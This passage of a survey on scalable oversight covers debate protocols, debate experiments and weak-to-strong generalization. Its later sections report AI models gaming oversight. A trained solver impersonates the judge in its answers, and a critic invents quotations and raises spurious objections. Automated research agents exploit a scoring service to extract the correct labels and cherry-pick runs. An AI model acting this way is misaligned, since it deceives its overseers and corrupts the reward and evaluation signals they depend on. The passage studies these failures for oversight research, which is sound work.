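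Another version allows for raters who disagree. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, Alice might estimate a 75% chance that a rater would find a serious flaw in one study. If Bob objects, the judge asks several raters and compares their answers with Alice's estimate. Small errors in these estimates can accumulate, so the theorem requires that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K × ε.

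The number of human judgements grows with K², so for an argument of T steps the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. It doesn't save work on the hundred-step argument, which would need K to be well below 10. K is close to 100 there, because lowering each step's probability of being right from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance that all hundred are right to about 90%.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

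*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate that is meant to avoid writing out the whole argument. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. A human judges the last subclaim.

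In each round, the prover gains or loses the difference between the estimate and what the next round shows. The prover has to identify a mistake in the estimates, but the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw in the argument. In the false hundred-step argument, the estimator can say that the conclusion is false and that each step is 99% likely to be right, which is consistent if exactly one step is wrong.

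Suppose the prover picks a step at random and bets that 99% is too low. If the step is right, the prover gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 points. If it is wrong, the prover loses 0.99. The average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The prover can gain only if it has information about where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, if each claim splits into few subclaims, then for any prover there is an estimator that leaves almost no such gain and needs only moderately more computing power. The prover's average reward is then limited by how often its answers are correct, apart from a small error term.

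### The stability condition

An honest prover also needs to win when the conclusion is true. For this, the argument must be stable. Suppose each subclaim's probability of coming out wrong is at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are related,

P(conclusion comes out wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. For that conclusion to fail, 50 of the 200 favourable results would have to be wrong, so each would need a 25% chance of being wrong to make failure certain. This gives ρ = 4.

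A true argument that needs all hundred steps is much less stable. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each estimate is then off by only one percentage point, but together they imply that the conclusion is certainly false, so ρ = 100.

An honest prover earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is split to reach the last subclaim. With one split, this minimum is 1/16 for the drug example and 1/10,000 for the hundred-step example. The smaller the reward, the harder it is for training to separate honest provers from dishonest ones.

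Splitting the argument gradually is necessary because the estimator's computation grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, but it doesn't solve the problem. If each claim splits into two, seven rounds of splitting cover up to 128 steps. Each split has ρ = 2, so the guaranteed reward is 1/2^8, or 1/256. The new protocol offers no advantage on this argument, because a critic who picked one of 128 steps at random would find a single flaw with probability 1/128.

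The protocol therefore protects the judge from the false hundred-step argument but may also reject a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell the two apart. The honest prover will fail only if it can't find even one stable way to support the conclusion. They suggest that software could check mathematical proofs, which often depend on every step, while debate handles conclusions drawn from many pieces of uncertain evidence.

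A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The revision defines stability through each subclaim's overall probability, whereas the earlier version used conditional probabilities. Three coauthors found the error.

### From a theorem to a trained system

A proof that good strategies exist doesn't show that training will find them. The proof for prover-estimator debate constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Nobody could run this procedure on a hard question, because it requires the true answers, which the debate is supposed to reveal. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate.

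Irving and colleagues described how training might go wrong even if honesty is the best strategy. Both debaters could learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, since they no longer encounter any. One could then return to lying and win for a while. To keep the estimator strong as a critic, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating it several times for every update to the prover.

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe. Marie Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched one that relies on debate training to help produce honest systems. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), this depends on debate supplying a trustworthy reward, and on further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

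Convergence means training settles on strategies close to the best ones. Exploration matters because training can't reward an argument that a debater never tries. If a debater would produce the decisive rebuttal once in a million attempts, 10,000 debates have about a 1% chance of including it. The theorems don't address this, because they compare strategies regardless of how a system came to use them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the safety case has many more gaps, including the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims.

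### What the proofs assume about people

In all these theorems, the judge's answers to the final questions define what is correct. The proofs show how debate can extend human judgement to questions people couldn't answer alone, but they assume there is no judgement gap on the questions people do answer.

A judge with high average accuracy can still pick the wrong winner, because debaters choose which question reaches the judge. Suppose a judge in the prime-counting game correctly classifies 95% of the numbers in a range of 1,048,576 and gets about 52,000 wrong. Bob chooses which half to dispute, so if he can predict just one of these mistakes, he can steer the debate towards it and beat an honest Alice.

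Random disagreement between raters is less of a problem because the 2023 protocols allow for it, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if people consistently give wrong answers to some questions. Irving and colleagues were concerned about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They suggested better instructions, training for judges and majority votes, though voting can't correct a shared bias.

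Researchers also ask whether people can judge debates about concepts they don't understand. Suppose two debaters disagree about a step in a long mathematical proof, but agree that every "forgetful functor" is unique, that every "left adjoint" is unique, and that a third object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. A judge who doesn't know these terms can still conclude that the third object is unique. But much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody can reduce to mechanical rules, and it is less clear that a judge could settle those disputes this way.

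Irving and colleagues regard it as an empirical question whether people are good enough judges, and experiments have so far given mixed results. For questions that debate can't settle, they want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. Developers would notice if debaters did this so often that debate became useless, but they might not notice if a debater persuaded the judge of an answer when it should have admitted ignorance.

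## Debate in experiments

Most researchers who test debate use questions with known answers and measure how often a judge picks the right answer after hearing the arguments. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single answer and responds to the judge's questions, with no opponent.

### Consultants who have to defend a false answer

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst-case version of RLHF, where a model that has learned to please its raters may argue well for something false. They assigned each consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, so a judge could not score well by always trusting the consultant.

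In ordinary use, however, a model argues for the answer it has produced, which may be right far more than half the time. In the experiment, judges with human consultants were right 74% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the consultant defended a false answer. Since consultants defended true and false answers equally often, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the truth. If the consultant had instead chosen its own answer and been right 90% of the time, and judges had reacted in the same way, their accuracy would have been 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 85%, slightly higher than the 84% they achieved with debate.

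The calculation is rough, because judges would probably trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right. Consultancy's average score also doesn't show how judges do on false answers, which matter most for oversight. The judges in this example would still accept 40% of them. Some later experiments use open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer.

### A passage that only the debaters can read

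Michael and colleagues used hard questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test also used in the sandwiching experiments. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not. Each debater defended one of two answers and could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software marked these quotes as genuine. The judge decided when to end the debate, with a small points penalty for every extra round. On average, a debate revealed 3.5% of the story.

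All the judges were human. When the debaters were also human, most of them from New York University's debate team, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for human consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which is not a significant difference. Judges did better when GPT-4 defended a false answer (87%) than when it defended a true one (74%), perhaps because its poor lying gave it away.

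Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that debate will improve as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy will get worse. Their review of the mistakes also suggests this. In 52% of the consultancies with wrong verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates with wrong verdicts, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which a better debater might have found. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and the differences between GPT-4 and the human experts were not statistically significant.

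Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid QuALITY passages from the judge but used language models as debaters. They tested humans and weaker language models as judges. The table compares their results with those of the earlier study. Khan and colleagues' baseline is the judge's accuracy with neither the passage nor a debate.

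| Study and debaters | Judges | Baseline | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | People | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, language models | People | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, language models | Language models | 48% (no help) | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when debaters were optimised to be more persuasive, which is encouraging for a method that rewards persuasion. In both studies, though, the debaters helped the judge both by exposing each other's errors and by finding the few relevant lines in a long text that the judge couldn't see.

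### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. The judges were all language models weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when consultants had to defend a randomly assigned answer. On tasks where the judge could see all the material, however, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. Consultants misleading the judge may therefore explain much of debate's lead over consultancy on those tasks.

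*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the May 2026 paper by Elasky and colleagues, avoids both complications. The judge sees the whole problem, and no debater has to defend an answer it would reject. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, which is the same model in a different role, agrees or disagrees with it. Both then write two rounds of arguments, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer explains its own solution and there is no critic.

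The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program has to pass a set of tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. An ARC puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The table gives the five pairings, the share of problems each model could solve alone, and the effect of replacing consultancy with debate.

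| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

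Consultancy worked better when the judge had a simpler prompt, so the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as more reliable.

### Macro-F1

Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a judge can score well by accepting everything. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts them all is 70% accurate but has told the developers nothing. Macro-F1 avoids this by scoring the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaging the two scores. For either class,

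F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the class of incorrect solutions, a hit is an incorrect solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct solution it rejects, and a miss is an incorrect solution it accepts. The judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.82 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 60 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 incorrect ones has an F1 of 0.86 on correct solutions and 0.67 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.76. Its accuracy is 80%, only ten points higher than that of the judge that accepts everything.

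### Why debate helped some judges and not others

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when shown only the solution. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain from the critic's arguments. The debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough to make a pairing successful.

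The judges also used the critic's argument differently. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached a correct verdict and checked whether it had worked through the problem itself. Judges in the successful pairings had done so in at least 88% of cases under both consultancy and debate. With a critic, gpt-oss-20B did so in only 31% of cases, down from 82% under consultancy, and Qwen3-4B fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to summarise the disagreement without checking who was right.

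Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. A simpler explanation is that debate needs a sufficiently capable judge, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) does describe a capability threshold. The judge's own solve rate doesn't show where the threshold is. Gemini 3 Flash solved an eighth of its puzzles and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved more than half of its programming problems and did not, though the two tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

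Nearly all of the gain from debate came from the critic's first statement. When the judge saw only that statement and the proposer's solution, its macro-F1 was statistically indistinguishable from its score after a full debate, and the verdicts agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. Extra computation alone did not explain the advantage, because running two independent consultants on the programming problems still performed worse than debate.

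Judges who benefited ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer who trusted the critic could use its verdict instead of the judge's. The judge is needed when the critic might mislead, but these critics had not been trained to win. Their errors were mostly approvals of bad solutions, and they seldom reported faults that did not exist. The result shows that a judge can use a mostly honest critic, which is easier than resisting a deceptive one.

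### The costlier kind of error

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, debate lowered judges' acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while their rejection rate for correct solutions stayed roughly the same. Opus 4.5 differed somewhat because it rejected too many correct solutions without arguments, so the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them.

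Accepting a wrong solution (a false positive) usually does more harm in a reward signal than rejecting a correct one. Suppose a policy can answer a question in three ways, two correct and one wrong, and initially uses each equally often. The judge gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and rejected answers 0, and β = 0.1.

| Judge's mistake | Reward for the three answers (correct, correct, wrong) | Wrong answers after training |
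|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 0 | About 1 in 44,000 |
| Rejects one correct answer | 0, 1, 0 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| Accepts the wrong answer | 1, 1, 1 | 1 in 3 |

The policy can still earn the reward after the false rejection by giving the other correct answer, but nothing discourages it from giving the wrong one after the false acceptance. False rejections become serious when a judge rejects every correct answer to a question, because the policy then has no rewarded correct answer to learn from.

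Elasky and colleagues measured only the quality of the labels and did not train a policy on them, so the benefit in training is an inference. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, and both tasks had answers that a program could check. They only hypothesize that the same mechanism applies to work that is harder to check, such as designing an experiment.

### People with opinions of their own

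All of those judges were AI models, and the people who judged the QuALITY debates had no prior opinion about an obscure story. Judges of real disputes often already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, although people with mainstream views benefited more.

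In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a short exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

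The human result is promising but modest. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the debate group started below that while the consultancy group started slightly above it, so some of the debate group's larger gain could be a return towards the average. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised final accuracy to 65.3%.

Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The fall is consistent with the failures of the smaller judges in Elasky's experiment, and suggests that developers can't assume an AI judge will respond to a debate as a person would.

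### Training models by debate

Most debate experiments have tested only how the arguments affect a judge's verdicts. Training debaters is a harder test, because they learn whatever persuades the judge. An early attempt, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained a model to debate itself on QuALITY questions, with each side assigned an answer. The accuracy of the judge, also a language model, rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the judge gave no such improvement.

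In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked whether debate also improves a model's answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. One copy, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Training in both roles updated the same underlying model, while the judge stayed fixed. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not for training.

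Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell, which is over-optimisation with an AI judge in place of a reward model. She began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

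With Bob as the critic, the reliability of the judge's verdicts stayed roughly steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held up after its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

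The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so some of the delay in exploiting the judge may be due to slower training. The evidence for the higher peak comes from only three runs without a critic and four with one, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty.

### What the critic learned

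Debate made Alice's answers more accurate, but it did not make Bob more honest. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But he earned more reward by winning votes against Alice, and by the end he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, he often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question.

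In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques also grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though such a short limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They describe other work on easier mathematics problems in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic won votes with spurious objections.

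With the weakened judge, adding a reply from Alice kept the verdicts more reliable than a critique alone, and her accuracy came close to the level reached with the standard judge. The reply helped even though Alice also resorted to capital letters and accusations against Bob. With the standard judge, the reply made no difference, as in Elasky's experiment.

Kenton and colleagues then told Alice to give wrong answers, as a mild test of whether training could correct a model that starts out with bad aims. Her accuracy began much lower, but training overrode the instruction, and her peak accuracy was similar to her peak without it. This happened with and without Bob, so the recovery can't be attributed to debate. A prompt is also easier to override than a tendency learned in training, and they did not test a model with a hidden aim.

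It is unclear how much the critic needs to learn. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented the decline, but selecting the most effective critiques added almost nothing. The Google DeepMind researchers, by contrast, found that fixed critics worked no better than no critic, and concluded that Bob must train alongside Alice.

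The methods differ enough to explain the disagreement. Selection works on one question at a time, so it can't produce a trick that a model learns on one problem and reuses on the next. Arcadia's main experiment also had only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

A final experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge may limit what a critic can contribute. They trained two versions of the critic, Bob, both with access to the correct verdicts. The version rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do it well, but the version rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

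## Weak supervisors training stronger models

Weak-to-strong supervision relies on the stronger model to work out the intended task from a weak evaluator's flawed labels, whereas critiques and debate try to improve the evaluator's judgements. A model that can write complicated code may already be able to tell whether the code does what a user asked. Its supervisor would then only need to get the model to use that knowledge.

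Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested at OpenAI whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor, which made the experiments fast, and chose tasks with known answers so they could check the results.

### The 2023 experiments

The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to half of a data set and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on these weak labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels and treated its accuracy as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

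PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor accuracy of 60%, a student accuracy of 72% and a ceiling of 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. In the most extreme pairings, a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, supervised GPT-4.

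| Task | What the student predicts | PGR with weak labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | A yes-or-no answer, such as whether a reply to a science question is correct | Above 0.2 even across very large gaps, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 across some small gaps |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which of two responses a human rater preferred | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

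Reward modelling is the task closest to human oversight, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for models that surpass people. Even a student with a PGR of 1 would not narrow the judgement gap, because the experiment counts the human raters' recorded preferences as correct. The student would match an ordinary reward model, including any mistakes the raters shared. The experiment also doesn't show how well these reward models would withstand optimisation, because the researchers didn't train a policy on them.

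Two changes helped on some tasks. In bootstrapping, a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises a larger one still. This improved results on chess, where PGR had fallen as students got larger, but made little difference on the language benchmarks and none on reward modelling. On reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which response the rater preferred, raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2.

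### Why a student can surpass its teacher

In a simplified experiment, Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak model's. The student they trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels, because random errors have no pattern for a student to learn. Reward models tolerate random rater errors for the same reason.

A small model's mistakes aren't random, but they may still be hard for a larger model to reproduce. Larger student models agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although all were trained to match its labels. This surprised the researchers, since a larger model has more capacity to memorise the mistakes.

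The teacher and student may also know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) investigates whether complementary knowledge explains how a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of questions, so at least one would be right on 88%. The student would then need only part of their combined knowledge to reach 75%.

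The student can also learn its supervisor's errors. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would match the supervisor and score a PGR of 0. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even during the first pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends, on theoretical grounds, limiting how long the student trains on weak labels. It also finds that the student's results depend heavily on the weak model's accuracy and calibration.

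### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce this copying by also training the student on its own opinion. They rounded the student's prediction to "yes" (1) or "no" (0) and mixed it with the weak label:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70% and the student gives it 20%. Ordinary training would push the student towards 70%. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident in it. The value of α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training so that the student can first learn from the supervisor what the task is.

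The student could become confident in the same answer for every example. To prevent this, the researchers set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". That made sense because they had balanced the data sets, but it is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it made smaller students slightly worse. The method relies on the student being right when it confidently disagrees with the supervisor. If the student and supervisor share a mistake, both parts of the target reinforce it.

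### Errors that are easy to copy

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues built weak supervisors that used only some of the features available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's reasoning exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor.

They made copying even easier by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The labels were exactly as accurate as before, so the drop came entirely from how easily the student could predict them. The student acts like the human simulator in ARC's thought experiment, except that it predicts a small model's judgements instead of a person's.

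### Nine automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents searched for better methods. The teacher was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student was a 4-billion-parameter one. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23.

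The researchers then started nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a separate workspace and a vague direction to explore, such as reweighting the training data. The agents chose their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. They could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and get back a PGR.

The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. When the researchers ran nine agents without separate directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and ended at almost three times the human score, well below 0.97.

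The comparison with people is uneven. Two people can work at most 336 hours in seven days, and these two were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also started with the authors' code for the known methods. Still, $18,000 is a modest price for closing most of a gap that the existing methods had left open.

### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, which they called EM Posterior, combines the teacher's label with the student's own prediction, weighting each by how reliable it seems on that comparison.

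The method first asks the untrained student which response is better. It repeats the question in several wordings and with the responses in both orders, because a model may favour whichever comes first. It then averages the answers to get the student's initial judgement, which it treats as less reliable if the answers vary widely.

Next, the method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of comparison. Because it has no correct answers to check against, it finds the error rates that make the teacher's labels most probable, given the teacher's confidence, the student's prediction and whether the teacher and student agree.

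It then combines the two sources by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, while the teacher chooses B and is right on 60% of such comparisons. The probability that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%

The method therefore rejects the teacher's label, but with less confidence than the student had alone. It trains the student on these corrected probabilities, uses the trained student's improved predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and repeats the cycle once more. EM Posterior reached a PGR of 0.78. A simpler method trained the student on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and reached 0.68. Another, which weighted the labels with a contrast-consistent search probe, reached 0.93.

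All of these methods draw on what the student already knows. If the student preferred A only slightly, say at 55%, the same calculation would give A a 45% chance and keep the teacher's label.

### Results on other tasks and at larger scale

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers tested two of the agents' ideas from the chat task on mathematics and code, tuning only the settings. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about double the human baseline. The other idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much weaker on code.

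They also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels, as in the 55% example. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences badly, because they had the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first.

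Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but EM Posterior scored 0.78, well below the best result. One failed trial can't show whether a method that scored higher on the chat task would have done better in production or would have depended even more on the particular data and models.

### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents wrote and ran tests to find out which programs worked. They also worked out which programs came from the same language model and used that model's overall success rate to guess the labels.

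Agents also exploited the scoring service. An agent could change its answer to one test question, resubmit everything and see whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct answer. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained many versions that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation.

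Reporting only the best of several training runs inflates results even when every step looks legitimate. Suppose equally good runs vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point in measured accuracy. The best of 20 would score about 1.9 points above the average by luck alone. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling were 20 points, those 1.9 points would add nearly 0.1 to the PGR.

Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used such hacks, but none of the researchers had predicted them. Limiting submissions prevented the hacks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on unfamiliar data didn't expose the hacks, because those on mathematics and code also worked on the harder test questions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new data sets, as they did with mathematics and code. A later Anthropic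 study, from August 2026, had agents optimise several benchmarks at once and held out others.

Unlimited scoring also means that the chat result of 0.97 doesn't come from an independent test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods. The students learned from weak labels, but the agents used scores based on correct answers to decide which methods to keep. Supervisors of a model that surpasses them would have no such scores. They would have to choose a method that had worked on other tasks, and the code and production results show how uncertain it is that the method would work again.

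Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, which made the problem unusually well suited to automation. The company hopes better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train automated researchers to judge work that has no such measure, although someone would still have to decide whether those judgements were good.

### Where later methods use correct answers

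Other recent methods use correct answers earlier in the process. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether the teacher's answer is right. The student then learns only from the labels the network rates most likely to be correct. Training the network requires correct answers, but these can come from a different data set. On general-knowledge questions, 98% of the labels that a network trained on one benchmark selected from other benchmarks were correct.

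The following results are for a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, averaged over five sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model and training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6 |
| Student before training | 79.4 |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0 |
| Student trained on trusted weak labels | 87.1 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 87.0 |

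By the usual definition, the student has a PGR of 0.78 before any training, because it is already far more capable than the teacher. Random weak labels raise this to 0.97, so a high PGR doesn't always show that the supervision helped much. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student, which gives 87% for random labels and 101% for trusted ones. This objection applies less to the automated researchers' chat result, where the baselines included a carefully optimised prompt for the untrained student and most scored only about 0.2.

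The trust network worked less well when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Developers therefore need correct answers to similar questions, and those answers may not exist for work beyond human ability.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model to imitate a weaker teacher can lower its performance. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.3%. After the student was trained to imitate the teacher, its score fell to about 50%.

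They then transferred only what reinforcement learning had changed in the teacher. For each response, the student's reward is

log(teacher's probability after training / teacher's probability before training)

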